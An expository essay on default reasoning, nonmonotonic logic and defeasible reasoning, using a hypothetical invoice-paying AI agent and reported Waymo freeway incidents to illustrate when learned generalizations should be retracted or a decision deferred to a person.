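# Default reasoning and belief revision as guides to when AI systems should retract what they have learned

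## Why learned generalizations sometimes have to be taken back

Default reasoning means drawing conclusions from rules that usually hold, while accepting that further information may overturn those conclusions. Belief revision is the wider task of changing a body of beliefs to take in new information that may contradict it. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists study both because people and machines act on rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly" or "a bill from a familiar firm is genuine". Any system that learns from past cases ends up with rules like these, and the practical difficulty is knowing when to stop relying on one.

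One example comes from Waymo, a driverless-taxi company. By November 2026, it had been carrying passengers on Californian freeways for about a year. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Waymo said the construction-zone episodes caused no injuries or collisions. To return, the company must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

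Keeping to an open lane and passing slower vehicles is safe on nearly every mile of freeway. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports Waymo's claim of 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. But the same driving is dangerous behind a line of patrol cars that are slowing traffic on purpose.

A *generalization* is a rule that a learner has drawn from past cases and applies to new ones. A *default* is a rule that allows a conclusion unless known facts count against it. An *exception* is a case in which a default does not hold, though the default may still be worth keeping. *Retraction* means withdrawing a previously held conclusion or rule. *Distribution shift*, a term from machine learning, is a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it meets in use. Shift matters because all of a learner's evidence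 for a generalization comes from training, so a rule that held throughout training may still be applied to cases that were too rare there to affect what the system learned.

### Monotonicity, and why everyday inference violates it

Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, has no room for retraction. Write Σ for a set of premises, φ for a conclusion, and Σ ⊢ φ for "φ follows from Σ". The property that logicians call monotonicity then reads:

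If Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ, for any further premises Σ′.

A conclusion that follows deductively from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. This is because a conclusion follows when it is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. An extra premise can rule out some of these situations but cannot add any, so the conclusion is still true in all those that remain.

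Ordinary inference is *nonmonotonic*, meaning that adding a premise can remove a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses the stock example of a bird named Tweety. Someone who knows that Tweety is a bird, and that birds usually fly, infers that Tweety flies. On learning that Tweety is a penguin, the same person takes the inference back, even though none of the earlier premises has turned out false.

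Classical logic has trouble with rules that have exceptions, even when the exceptions are stated. Raymond Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) considers two obvious ways to state them. One is to write down that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly. If even one penguin exists, these statements contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. The other is to build the exceptions into the rule, so that every bird flies if it is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on. This version is consistent, but if all we know about Tweety is that she is a bird, we cannot conclude that she flies without first ruling out every exception on the list. The list also cannot be completed, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* points out, there are many exceptions that nobody has met yet and that we may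 be unable to imagine.

Reiter's alternative was a pattern of inference that begins "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume". He made this more exact by saying that if the system cannot deduce certain information from what it knows, it may draw the conclusion. For example, a system that cannot deduce that Tweety is an exception concludes that she flies. Monotonicity fails because the rule depends on a deduction *not* succeeding, and a new fact can make that deduction succeed. McDermott and Doyle's *Non-Monotonic Logic I* defines nonmonotonic systems as logics in which new axioms can invalidate old theorems. When defaults conflict, the same facts may support several complete and consistent sets of conclusions, each called an *extension* in Reiter's later logic.

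Reasoning from what one fails to find can lead to error. In Reiter's example, a traveller who sees no direct flight from Vancouver to New York in an airline schedule concludes that there is none. That is reasonable if the schedule is complete. If it has gaps, the same rule produces false conclusions just as readily, and nothing in the schedule indicates that flights are missing.

### An agent that pays invoices

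In an invented example, an AI agent handles a company's bills and pays invoices from known suppliers without checking them. It learned to do this from 1,000 past invoices, of which 4 were fraudulent. In 20 of the 1,000, the bank details differed from those on file, and these 20 included 3 of the 4 frauds.

| Past invoices from known suppliers | Genuine | Fraudulent | Total | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
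| Bank details unchanged | 979 | 1 | 980 | about 0.1% |
| Bank details changed | 17 | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| All | 996 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

The generalization "an invoice from a known supplier is genuine" was right 99.6 percent of the time and serves the company well as a default. But when an invoice arrives with a new account number, the agent has reason to stop assuming that it is genuine. The agent still has no grounds for concluding that it is fraudulent, since 17 of the 20 past invoices with new account numbers were genuine. The agent also has much less evidence about these invoices than about the rest. With only 20 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for their fraud rate runs from roughly 3 to 38 percent.

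Logicians have proposed weaker guarantees to replace monotonicity, which still limit when a new fact may overturn a conclusion. *Cautious monotony* requires that adding something the reasoner already concludes by default removes none of its other conclusions. The agent expects bank details to be unchanged, so confirming that they are unchanged must not remove its conclusion that the invoice is genuine. *Rational monotony*, which is stronger, requires that a new fact remove no conclusions unless the reasoner already expected the opposite of that fact. The agent has no expectation about whether an invoice arrives in the morning, so a morning arrival may not disturb its conclusion. A changed account number contradicts what the agent expected, so the principle allows it to overturn the conclusion. Cautious monotony is widely accepted, but rational monotony is more controversial, and the philosopher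 Robert Stalnaker has published a counterexample to it.

Doyle (1988), in *On Universal Theories of Defaults*, uses the example of a car to explain why an agent should not simply check everything. In the morning he packs the car and starts it without inspecting the engine. Let *b* be the benefit of getting to work, *c* the small effort of packing and starting, *C* the much larger effort of an inspection, and *p* the probability that the car works. If he assumes that the car works, he gains *b* − *c* when he is right and loses *c* + *C* when he is wrong, since he then has to inspect it anyway. If he inspects first, he ends with *b* − *C* when the car works and −*C* when it doesn't, neglecting *c* in both cases. The expected advantage of assuming over inspecting is *pC* − *c*, so assuming is better whenever *pC* is greater than *c*.

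The calculation comes out so favourably because a mistake about the car only wastes a little effort and postpones an inspection. A payment into a thief's account may be lost for good, and the calculation would have to include that loss. Doyle notes that designers avoid defaults where even a temporary error would be dangerous. Whether a 15 percent risk is tolerable therefore depends on the amount of money at stake as well as on the logic of the rule.

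### Exceptions and broken rules

Suppose the invoice with the new account number turns out to be fraudulent, making it an exception to the agent's rule. The agent should refuse the payment, and it would do well to treat changed details with more suspicion from then on. Dropping the rule altogether would be a mistake, because on past figures the agent would then be checking 980 invoices with unchanged details to catch one fraud.

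Suppose instead that criminals have broken into the company's own supplier file and replaced the account numbers. Fraudulent invoices now match the file, so checking invoices against it no longer separates risky cases from safe ones. Adding another exception to the old rule will not fix this, because the generalization itself has failed. The agent needs to withdraw the rule as well as its conclusion about a particular bill.

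A single bad case rarely settles which of these has happened, since the first fraud under the new conditions can look like any other. The rate of fraud in later invoices helps somewhat. Four frauds in the next thousand invoices would match the old record, while four in the next twenty would be very hard to reconcile with it. Whether a rule still holds also depends on what it means. Linguists have argued that "birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident left every surviving bird flightless, because the sentence is about what is normal for birds, not how many of them fly. They may be right about the sentence, but an agent that acted on it would be wrong about every bird it met. A learned rule that guides action should be judged by the cases the agent will actually meet.

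Distribution shift and the failure of a rule can each occur without the other. If the company opens an office abroad and gains a new set of honest suppliers, the situations have changed but the rule still holds. If the 1,000 invoices came from an unusually lucky period, the rule was poor from the start and could fail without any change in the world.

### Four separate questions

An agent in this position needs several things that are easy to confuse, and theories that supply one of them often do not address the others.

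The agent had concluded that the invoice was genuine, and the new account number cancels that conclusion. A theory of how conclusions are withdrawn has to specify which information cancels which inference and what the agent believes afterwards.

An agent that retracts its conclusion that an invoice is genuine must also withdraw whatever depended on that conclusion, which may include a scheduled payment and an entry for it in a cash forecast. Withdrawing too much is also an error. Learning that Tweety is a penguin is no reason to doubt that she has wings, though it may be a reason to doubt that she has the strong muscles that flying birds need. The philosopher Robert Koons has proposed that causal connections between properties determine which other conclusions an exception should cast doubt on.

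A logic of defaults assumes that the contrary fact is already among the premises, so it does not explain how the agent notices that something is wrong. The new account number may have been on the invoice all along without the agent comparing it with the file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on nonmonotonic logic distinguishes retraction after new information from retraction after further analysis of information already in hand, and most formal work has dealt with the first kind. In the case of the altered supplier file, even analysis may turn up nothing, because all the records the agent can consult agree.

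*Deferral* means handing a decision to a human, or asking before acting. It takes people's time and attention, so an agent that defers on every invoice is of little use, but if it never defers, it will eventually pay a fraudulent one. When the agent should defer depends on how likely the possible outcomes are and how bad they would be, and a default alone contains neither.

In *What's Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logic*, Israel (1980) argued that the motivation for the new non-monotonic logics confused questions about proof, or what follows from given premises, with questions about knowledge, or what somebody ought to believe. This is a strong objection to treating such a logic as a complete theory of when to change one's mind. It is a weaker objection to using the logic only to specify how a conclusion is withdrawn, while something else detects when withdrawal is needed.

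### Where the ideas came from

Aristotle distinguished the exceptionless deductions of science from practical reasoning with generalizations that hold only "for the most part", but for many centuries logicians studied deduction almost exclusively. Philosophers in several fields returned to reasoning with such generalizations in the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on defeasible reasoning. In 1930 David Ross described prima facie obligations, which give a good but defeasible reason to think one ought to do something. H. L. A. Hart told a meeting in 1949 that a claim to a contract can fail in law even when the standard definition of a contract is satisfied. Roderick Chisholm applied the idea to perception. If something looks red, that is a reason to believe it is red, but the reason loses its force if all the light in the room is red. From 1967 John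 Pollock developed this into a general theory of reasons and their *defeaters*, meaning information that removes the justification for a conclusion.

Researchers in artificial intelligence reached the same conclusion by a different route. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a strategy will achieve its goal. They ran into the *frame problem*, which is that such a program needs a way to establish everything that an action leaves unchanged. Painting a box does not move it, nor does switching on a light, and nobody can write a separate axiom for each such fact. The natural remedy is to assume by default that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. In *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Sandewall (2008)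 recalls building a system in 1967 that had an "unless" operator and stored the justification of each proposition so that it could retract the proposition later. In the early 1970s, opponents of logic in the field criticized it for being monotonic. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, replied in effect by treating default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. McCarthy (1988) dated the proper start of the formal field to three papers of 1980: Reiter's, McDermott and Doyle's, and his own on circumscription, which presumes that a situation is as free of abnormalities as the known facts allow. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson presented a theory of how a rational body of beliefs should change when new information contradicts it. Makinson and Gärdenfors later connected this theory to default reasoning. Given a set of beliefs *T*,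 one can say that β follows by default from α exactly when revising *T* to include α yields a set that contains β.

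## How default logic applies and blocks a rule

Reiter's default logic separates what a reasoner knows from what it may assume. A set *W* holds facts, which the reasoner treats as certain. A set *D* holds defaults, each of which has three parts:

A : B / C

The reasoner must already have established the *prerequisite* A. It must also be able to assume the *justification* B consistently, which means that it has not established ¬B, the negation of B. If both conditions hold, it may add the *conclusion* C to its beliefs.

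For the invoice agent, let K stand for "this invoice comes from a known supplier" and P for "pay it without checking". Its payment rule is K : P / P. The agent pays without checking if the supplier is known and nothing shows that it should not. This default is called *normal* because its justification and conclusion are the same.

The difficult part is the word "consistently". In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) say the key question is what the justification has to be consistent with. Reiter required it to be consistent with everything the reasoner ends up believing, including the conclusions of its other defaults. This looks circular, because the agent must apply its rules to reach its final beliefs but must know those beliefs to apply the rules. Reiter's solution was to guess the final beliefs and then test the guess.

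Let *S* be a guess. Define Γ(*S*) as the smallest set of statements that meets three conditions:

- It contains every fact in *W*.
- It contains everything that follows deductively from its own members.
- For every default A : B / C in *D*, if it contains A, and ¬B is not in *S*, then it contains C.

A set *E* is an extension when *E* = Γ(*E*), meaning that if the agent uses *E* to decide which defaults are allowed, the facts and those defaults produce exactly *E*.

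Suppose the only fact is K. If the agent guesses that it will believe only K, nothing in the guess contradicts P, so the payment rule produces P. The result differs from the guess, so the guess fails. If the agent guesses K and P, the rule again produces P, and the result matches the guess. If the agent guesses K and ¬P, the guess blocks the payment rule, but Γ yields only K because no fact or rule supports ¬P, so this guess fails too. Brewka and colleagues use the term groundedness for the requirement that each belief in an extension have a sufficient reason to be there. This requirement prevents an agent from blocking a default by inventing an objection.

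### Finding extensions by hand

*A tutorial on default reasoning* (Antoniou, 1998) gives an equivalent procedure that needs no guessing. It uses one list, *In*, for what the agent currently believes and another, *Out*, for statements the agent must never believe.

1. Put the facts and their deductive consequences in *In*, and leave *Out* empty.
2. Choose an unused default whose prerequisite is in *In* and whose justification is not contradicted by anything there.
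3. Add its conclusion to *In*, with whatever now follows, and add the negation of its justification to *Out*.
4. Repeat until no unused default can apply.
5. If the two lists have no statement in common, *In* is an extension. If they share one, this order of rules has failed.

Running the procedure with the defaults in every possible order finds every extension. For an ordinary invoice, *In* starts with K, and the payment rule adds P to *In* and ¬P to *Out*. No rule is left to apply and the lists do not overlap, so the agent pays.

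Now let B stand for "the bank details have changed". If the company adopts a strict policy that the agent never pays such an invoice unchecked, B and the policy together imply ¬P before any default has applied. The payment rule therefore fails its consistency test, and the only extension contains ¬P. The agent has retracted its conclusion, but the payment rule is still in *D* and can apply to later invoices.

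The company might prefer a rule that allows exceptions, such as a change the supplier announced in person. It would then add a caution rule, B : ¬P / ¬P, under which the agent may not pay without checking if the details have changed and nothing shows that it may. If K and B are facts, both rules can apply at the start, and the outcome depends on which is applied first.

| Rule applied first | Final beliefs (*In*) | Must stay out (*Out*) | Effect on the other rule |
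|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule | K, B, P | ¬P | Caution rule cannot apply |
| Caution rule | K, B, ¬P | P | Payment rule cannot apply |

Both runs succeed, so there are two extensions. Brewka and colleagues show the same pattern with a professor who chairs her department, given that professors normally teach and chairs normally do not.

### Priorities between rules

Most people would say the caution rule should override the payment rule. Only known suppliers have bank details on file, so every invoice with changed details comes from a known supplier, just as every penguin is a bird. The caution rule is therefore narrower, and the *specificity principle* gives the narrower rule precedence. Reiter's logic does not contain this principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on defeasible reasoning notes, so a designer has to add it. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985)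 formalizes the preference for the answer that rests on more specific knowledge. The simplest remedy is to rank the defaults and apply the highest-ranked applicable one first. If the caution rule ranks higher, the agent reaches ¬P, the payment rule can no longer apply, and one preferred extension remains.

Specificity is one ground for a ranking among several. Antoniou also lists authority, as when federal law overrides state law, the recency of a law, and the reliability of a source. The drawback he sees in fixed rankings is that the user has to supply all of them in advance, and they cannot change with circumstances. In 1994 Gerhard Brewka proposed letting the reasoner draw conclusions about the priorities themselves, but this brings back an old difficulty. If each of two defaults recommends giving priority to the other, the theory has no extension, even though both defaults are normal.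 (Specificity can also be computed from the defaults, using a ranking of situations by how normal they are.)

Even an agreed ranking may leave the answer open when rules form chains. Suppose the agent has three defaults, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Large invoices are urgent.
- Large invoices wait until the end of the month.
- Urgent invoices go out today.

When a large invoice arrives, an agent that always applies the strongest applicable rule decides to hold it, because it has not yet concluded that the invoice is urgent. By the time it reaches that conclusion, the decision to hold the invoice has blocked the strongest rule, which would have sent it out today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on non-monotonic logic reports a long dispute over cases with this structure. Brewka and Eiter argue that the invoice should go out today. Delgrande and Schaub reply that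 such a set of rules is incoherent, while John Horty has argued that the rules are coherent when read as conditional commands. Two agents with identical rules and rankings could therefore retract different conclusions.

A designer can avoid rankings by writing the exception into the justification. The rule K : (P and not B) / P cannot apply once the agent knows that the details have changed. That knowledge gives no reason to believe ¬P, so it works like an undercutting defeater, which only breaks the link between a reason and its conclusion. Antoniou shows why chains of defaults often need this form. High-school dropouts are typically adults, and adults are typically employed, so two normal defaults lead from "Bill is a dropout" to "Bill is employed". Adding "and not a dropout" to the justification of the employment rule stops the unwanted step. The agent can apply the rule without proving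 that an adult finished school, but the designer has to think of dropouts when writing it.

### Credulous and sceptical reasoning

Some conflicting rules have no natural ranking. In the Nixon diamond example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. Neither group is a subset of the other, so specificity cannot rank the two rules. One extension contains "Nixon is a pacifist" and the other contains its negation.

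A *credulous* reasoner accepts whatever at least one extension supports, and a *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what every extension supports. The credulous reasoner can accept either view of Nixon, though no single extension contains both, while the sceptical reasoner accepts neither. Antoniou thinks credulous reasoning suits a lawyer preparing a case, who needs to know whether a claim can be supported, and sceptical reasoning suits someone who must give definite advice.

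Without a ranking, a credulous invoice agent may select the extension in which it pays. A sceptical agent believes neither P nor ¬P, and the logic does not determine whether it then pays. That depends on how its software is designed. If the software pays only after deriving P, the invoice waits, which protects the company only if waiting is safe. If the software pays unless it has derived ¬P, the money goes out unchecked.

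Sceptical reasoning can still accept too much. Suppose Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, and both doves and hawks are normally politically active. Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so every extension contains "Nixon is politically active", although the two arguments for it contradict each other. Horty argued that such *floating conclusions* are acceptable when the value of drawing conclusions is high relative to the harm from mistakes, and that reasoners should avoid them as errors become more harmful. By this standard, if an agent finds that an invoice is payable under either of two contradictory accounts of who sent it, it should hesitate before transferring a large sum on that basis.

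Default logic can fail to yield an expected conclusion from an "either/or" fact. If Smith is either Amish or a Quaker, and members of both groups are normally pacifists, default logic does not yield the conclusion that Smith is a pacifist. Neither rule applies, because neither "Smith is Amish" nor "Smith is a Quaker" is established on its own.

The opposite error matters more for retraction. Antoniou takes an example from David Poole in which a robot has two arms, one of them is broken, and nobody knows which. By default, an arm is usable if it is consistent to assume that it is usable and not broken. Each arm passes this test because nobody has established that it in particular is broken, so both arms are usable in the single extension. If an agent with the same form of rule knew that criminals controlled one of two suppliers' accounts, but not which, it would pay both suppliers.

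The error depends on how the designer writes the exception. Suppose instead that the payment rules are normal and that a strict rule forbids unchecked payment to any compromised account. Concluding that the first supplier can be paid then implies that its account is safe, so the second account must be the compromised one and the second payment is blocked. This gives two extensions with one payment in each, and a sceptical agent makes neither payment. Torsten Schaub's constrained default logic also gives two extensions, because it requires the justifications of all applied rules to be consistent with one another. But the same requirement would prevent a traveller from packing both a sweater in case the weather is bad and a swimsuit in case it is good, which is sensible even though the two assumptions cannot both be true.

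### When extensions exist

Reiter proved in his original paper that a theory has at least one extension if all its defaults are normal and its language has no priorities. A normal default adds exactly the statement it tested for consistency, so applying it cannot undermine its own justification, and later defaults can apply only if their conclusions are consistent with what it added.

Normal theories have another property, *semi-monotonicity*, which limits how an agent can be taught caution. Adding more normal defaults may enlarge an existing extension but never destroys one. If an agent has only the payment rule and faces an invoice with changed details, its one extension contains P. When the company adds the caution rule, a second extension appears, but the first remains, so a credulous agent can still pay. To prevent the payment, the company needs a new fact, a priority between the rules,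 or sceptical reasoning.

Theories with other kinds of default may have no extension. Let R stand for "somebody has reviewed this invoice". The default : ¬R / R has no prerequisite. Under this rule, the agent records a review if nothing shows that one took place. If the agent applies the rule, it adds R, which contradicts the assumption the rule depends on. If it does not apply the rule, it leaves an applicable default unused, so neither choice gives an extension.

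Antoniou describes two views of this outcome. One is that the rule is nonsense and its author is to blame, as a programmer is for a bug. The other is that a reasoner should tolerate some bad rules, especially when it combines information from many sources and the pieces cause trouble only together. Łukaszewicz's *justified default logic* follows the second view. It stops before the step that would cause failure, so every theory has a result.

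Without such a safeguard, an agent that applies the sceptical definition literally could accept both P and ¬P. If there are no extensions, every statement belongs to all of them, because there is none from which it is missing. The agent therefore has to test separately for the absence of extensions and treat it as a fault.

### Why consistency is expensive to check

In 1992, Georg Gottlob established how hard these problems are for propositional default logic, in which statements contain no variables ranging over individuals. Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues recount in *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic* that deciding whether an extension exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which sorts problems by difficulty. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any at its level. The first level includes the class NP, whose problems have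 solutions that a computer can check quickly. At the second level, even checking a proposed solution may require solving problems from the first.

Restricting a system to normal defaults guarantees that an extension exists. However, Stillman (1992) showed in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* that deciding whether a given statement belongs to some extension, or to all of them, remains at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

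Brewka and colleagues trace the difficulty to two independent sources. The first is the search for a set of defaults that can apply together. Thirty defaults have more than a billion subsets, although a good algorithm does not have to try them all. The second is the ordinary deduction that each consistency test requires. Even if deduction took no time, the search would still be as hard as the hardest problems in NP or its counterpart, co-NP.

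The consistency test is computationally demanding because the agent must establish that no derivation of the contrary exists, from any combination of its facts and the conclusions of its other defaults. To use an ordinary rule, it only has to find one derivation of the rule's premises. Perlis, in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, calls the consistency test an oracle, because formal accounts of default reasoning tend to treat it as though some outside source supplied the answer. When statements may contain variables ranging over individuals, no algorithm can perform this test in every case. A program that searches for an ordinary proof in such a language will eventually find one if it exists, but no program can guarantee even this for default consequences.

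The agent also cannot consider only the rules that seem relevant. An extension has to satisfy every default in the theory, so the faulty rule about reviews would leave the agent with no extensions, even for a decision about stationery. For restricted classes such as normal defaults, there are methods that examine only the relevant rules.

A designer can make the test faster by storing simple records and checking whether a particular entry is present, but the faster test recognizes fewer exceptions. The invoice agent would look for the entry "details changed" and pay if it was missing. Suppose a supplier wrote last week to say that it had closed its old account, and an invoice now arrives with the old account number. The details match the file, so the lookup does not block the payment. The agent could detect the problem only by combining the letter with the invoice.

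### Circumscription and negation as failure

Circumscription withdraws a conclusion when the reasoner has to admit an abnormality. In the version in McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986), the payment rule would tell the agent to pay known suppliers unchecked unless the invoice is abnormal in some respect, and the caution rule would have its own abnormality condition. The agent considers only situations with as little abnormality as the facts permit, and accepts what is true in all of them. Nothing about an ordinary invoice has to be abnormal, so the agent pays it. When the bank details change, the invoice must be an exception to one rule or the other. P is then true in some of the least abnormal situations and false in others, so the agent withdraws P without adopting ¬P, as a sceptical reasoner would. Circumscription also handles "one or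 the other" statements better than Reiter's logic does. It yields the conclusion that Smith is a pacifist, and if compromised accounts count as abnormal, it supports paying neither of the two suppliers. However, it has no built-in preference for more specific rules, so priorities have to be added to provide one.

Under negation as failure, used in logic programming, a program withdraws a conclusion when a proof that used to fail begins to succeed. A program might contain the rule "pay *x* if *x* comes from a known supplier and *not* changed(*x*)", where the last condition holds if the program fails to prove that the details changed. Once somebody records the change, the proof succeeds and the payment no longer follows. The exception is a condition on the payment rule rather than a competing rule, so this program never reaches two answers. The program treats whatever it cannot prove as false,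 which Reiter called the *closed-world assumption*. This assumption is too strong for partial knowledge. An agent that knows only that one of two accounts is compromised cannot prove that the first is compromised or that the second is. It then concludes that neither is, which contradicts what it knows.

### Exceptions the agent cannot derive

Once an exception is among the facts, default logic determines what the agent should stop believing. When changed bank details remove P, the agent also drops the scheduled payment and the cash-forecast entry that rested on it, because every belief in an extension needs support. The agent keeps the forecast entry if a standing order independently supports it, and it keeps its conclusions about other invoices either way.

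Default logic gives a precise answer about when to retract a conclusion, but it may not be the best one. If a separate default lets the agent conclude that a bird has strong flight muscles, the agent will still believe that Tweety the penguin has them, because no fact or rule contradicts that conclusion. The logic also covers only beliefs, so if the agent sent money yesterday because it believed P, retracting P today does not reverse the payment.

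The larger limitation is that some exceptions are never included in the facts. McCarthy called the underlying difficulty the *qualification problem*. Crossing a river by rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other, and somebody can always think of another requirement. Defaults remove part of this burden. In Antoniou's example, a commuter who usually takes the bus leaves home without first ruling out strikes and icy roads, and changes his plan if he sees a strike notice.

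The commuter can change his plan because he reads the notice and knows what it means for buses. McCarthy states in *Circumscription* that such a conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. The invoice agent can fail to do this in several ways.

If criminals have altered the supplier file, the agent has the same facts as it would for a genuine invoice, so its extension is also the same. Neither changing the priorities nor reasoning more sceptically will distinguish the two cases.

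The agent may have evidence that its language cannot express. For example, the wording of an invoice may differ subtly from the supplier's usual style, but if the agent's language describes only suppliers, amounts and account numbers, no fact about style can enter *W*.

Finally, the agent may record a fact that no rule connects to payment, such as that the invoice came from an unfamiliar email address. A human clerk might well pause at this, but the fact does not contradict P, so the payment rule still passes its consistency test. In default logic, even an unusual fact is irrelevant if it contradicts nothing and triggers no rule.

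McCarthy offers a partial remedy for missing vocabulary. He argues that a reasoner's language should include a general category of things that may prevent the use of a boat, so that the reasoner can express the thought "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat". An invoice agent with a similar category could accept a colleague's warning that something is wrong with a bill and stop the payment without knowing what the problem is, but it would still depend on something else to produce the warning. McCarthy also suggests that a cautious program, having made a plan by circumscription, might look for further facts before carrying it out, though he does not specify how long it should look.

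### Conflict as a signal of doubt

When an agent's rules lead to two extensions with incompatible conclusions, it seems natural to ask a person. In a normal theory, any two different extensions contradict each other. The agent could ask whenever one extension contains P and another does not. With this policy and no priorities, it would have asked 20 questions about the 1,000 past invoices and caught 3 of the 4 frauds.

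It succeeds because somebody wrote a caution rule about the right feature. The fourth fraudulent invoice had unchanged details, so it produced a single extension and raised no question. After the attack on the supplier file, every fraudulent invoice that matched the altered records would also produce a single extension, so the agent would see no conflict even though its main safeguard had failed.

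Ranking the rules can also remove the conflict that signals a risk without reducing the risk itself. Ranking the caution rule first is harmless, since that rule prevents unchecked payment anyway. If the company ranked the payment rule first to avoid late fees, the agent would again have one preferred extension and no conflict, but based on past figures, 15 percent of the invoices with changed details would still be fraudulent.

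Extensions also do not measure how strong the opposing reasons are. Perlis imagines that Quakers have a 99 percent chance of being pacifists and Republicans a 90 percent chance of not being pacifists. Changing either figure to 60 percent would leave the same two extensions. The number of extensions does not measure strength either, since ten independent conflicts between pairs of rules produce 1,024 extensions, even if each conflict is trivial. Sandewall (2010) instead gives each rule a "doubt index", the proportion of exceptions to it. The rule that invoices from known suppliers are genuine would have an index of 0.4 percent.

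A designer also has to decide how far doubt should spread. Suppose the agent's rules conflict over whether a supplier has moved abroad, which would normally rule out a domestic transfer, while a separate, undisputed line of reasoning supports the transfer. Formalisms differ on whether the conflict about the move also casts doubt on the transfer. Under sceptical reasoning in Reiter's logic it does, because in one extension the supplier has moved and the transfer is ruled out. For an alarm, this is the more cautious behaviour, and it leads to more questions.

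Doubt that is not about any particular case is even harder to use. Perlis describes a zookeeper who has judged 1,000 birds healthy enough to fly and stands by each judgement, yet believes that some of the judgements must be wrong. He proved that a reasoner has inconsistent beliefs if it can list its default conclusions in this way and believes that at least one of those it still holds is false. If an invoice agent added to its facts that at least one of 1,000 invoices is fraudulent, while keeping a normal default that each is genuine, it would have 1,000 extensions, each treating a different invoice as the fraudulent one. A sceptical agent would then accept none of the invoices, and an agent that asked about every conflict would ask about all of them. Perlis suggests letting the contradiction trigger a repair that makes some conclusions tentative again. To choose which ones, the agent needs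 to know why it accepted each conclusion.

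## Defeaters and the record of reasons

New information can remove the support for a conclusion without counting against the conclusion itself. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* illustrates this with someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells her that some are not. He could be mistaken, but his word is a *rebutting defeater* because it is a reason to believe the opposite of her conclusion. Next Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. She still believes that Herbert said it, and she has no new evidence that he was wrong, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. But Simon's remark is an *undercutting defeater* because it means Herbert's word no longer gives her a reason to believe that some swans are not white.

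Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, defines two kinds of defeater. If P is a defeasible reason for believing Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q, and an undercutting defeater is a reason for doubting that P wouldn't be true unless Q were true.

For the invoice agent, let P be "the bank details match the supplier file" and Q be "this invoice is genuine". If the supplier denies sending the invoice, the denial rebuts Q, and the agent should refuse to pay. If the agent instead learns that somebody has tampered with the supplier file, this undercuts the inference from P to Q. The agent can no longer rely on the match, but it has no reason yet to think the invoice false, because a genuine invoice can match a corrupted file. It needs some other check, such as calling the supplier on a number taken from a signed contract.

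Pollock holds that these two kinds cover all defeat. *Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) objects that they omit some important ways of attacking an argument. One candidate is denying a premise, for example by pointing out that the agent misread a digit and the details never matched. Pollock could answer that the agent inferred the match from what it read, so the correction rebuts that earlier inference.

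### Why failed assumptions usually undercut

A learned rule depends on background conditions that the learner may never have represented. When one of these conditions fails, the old evidence usually stops indicating anything, and it rarely starts to indicate the opposite.

Suppose a software fault copies the account number from each incoming invoice into the supplier file just before the agent compares the two, so that every invoice matches. If the fault had been present for all 1,000 past invoices, the three frauds with changed details would also have matched, and the fraud rate among matching invoices would have been 0.4 percent instead of about 0.1 percent. A match would still be no reason to suspect fraud, since 996 of the 1,000 matching invoices would be genuine, but it would be no reason to trust an invoice either, because every fraudulent invoice would match too.

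Some exceptions to a default do rebut its conclusion, meaning that they give a reason for the opposite one. A slow vehicle ahead is normally a reason to pass, but a patrol car holding back traffic is a reason to stay behind it. News that criminals deliberately broke in and altered a supplier file makes a check against that file unreliable and also raises the probability of fraud, since they probably intend to use the altered file.

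Undercutting is harder for a designer to handle. The copying fault contradicts nothing, so it would not block a normal default. Pollock's reasons correspond to defaults that list each defeater as an exception, which works only for defeaters that someone foresaw.

### When a defeater is itself defeated

Simon's remark discredits Herbert's testimony, which was all that counted against the original argument, so the conclusion that all swans are white returns. Logicians call this *reinstatement*. Pollock's basic procedure starts by accepting the arguments that nothing attacks. It then rejects any argument that an accepted argument defeats, and reinstates an argument once everything that would defeat it has been rejected.

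The procedure cannot start if two arguments defeat each other and nothing else bears on them. In Pollock's example, Smith says that it is raining, and Jones, who is just as reliable, says that it is sunny. Pollock's answer is *collective defeat*, in which both arguments are defeated and the listener withholds belief. He thinks that credulous reasoners, who pick a side, are simply wrong, and that they confuse deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. If two picnic sites look equally good, choosing at random makes sense because either is better than no picnic. If the evidence is tied between two diseases, a random choice may lead to the wrong treatment and make the patient far worse. An agent needs a record of the tie to handle these cases differently, and it loses that information if it simply picks a belief.

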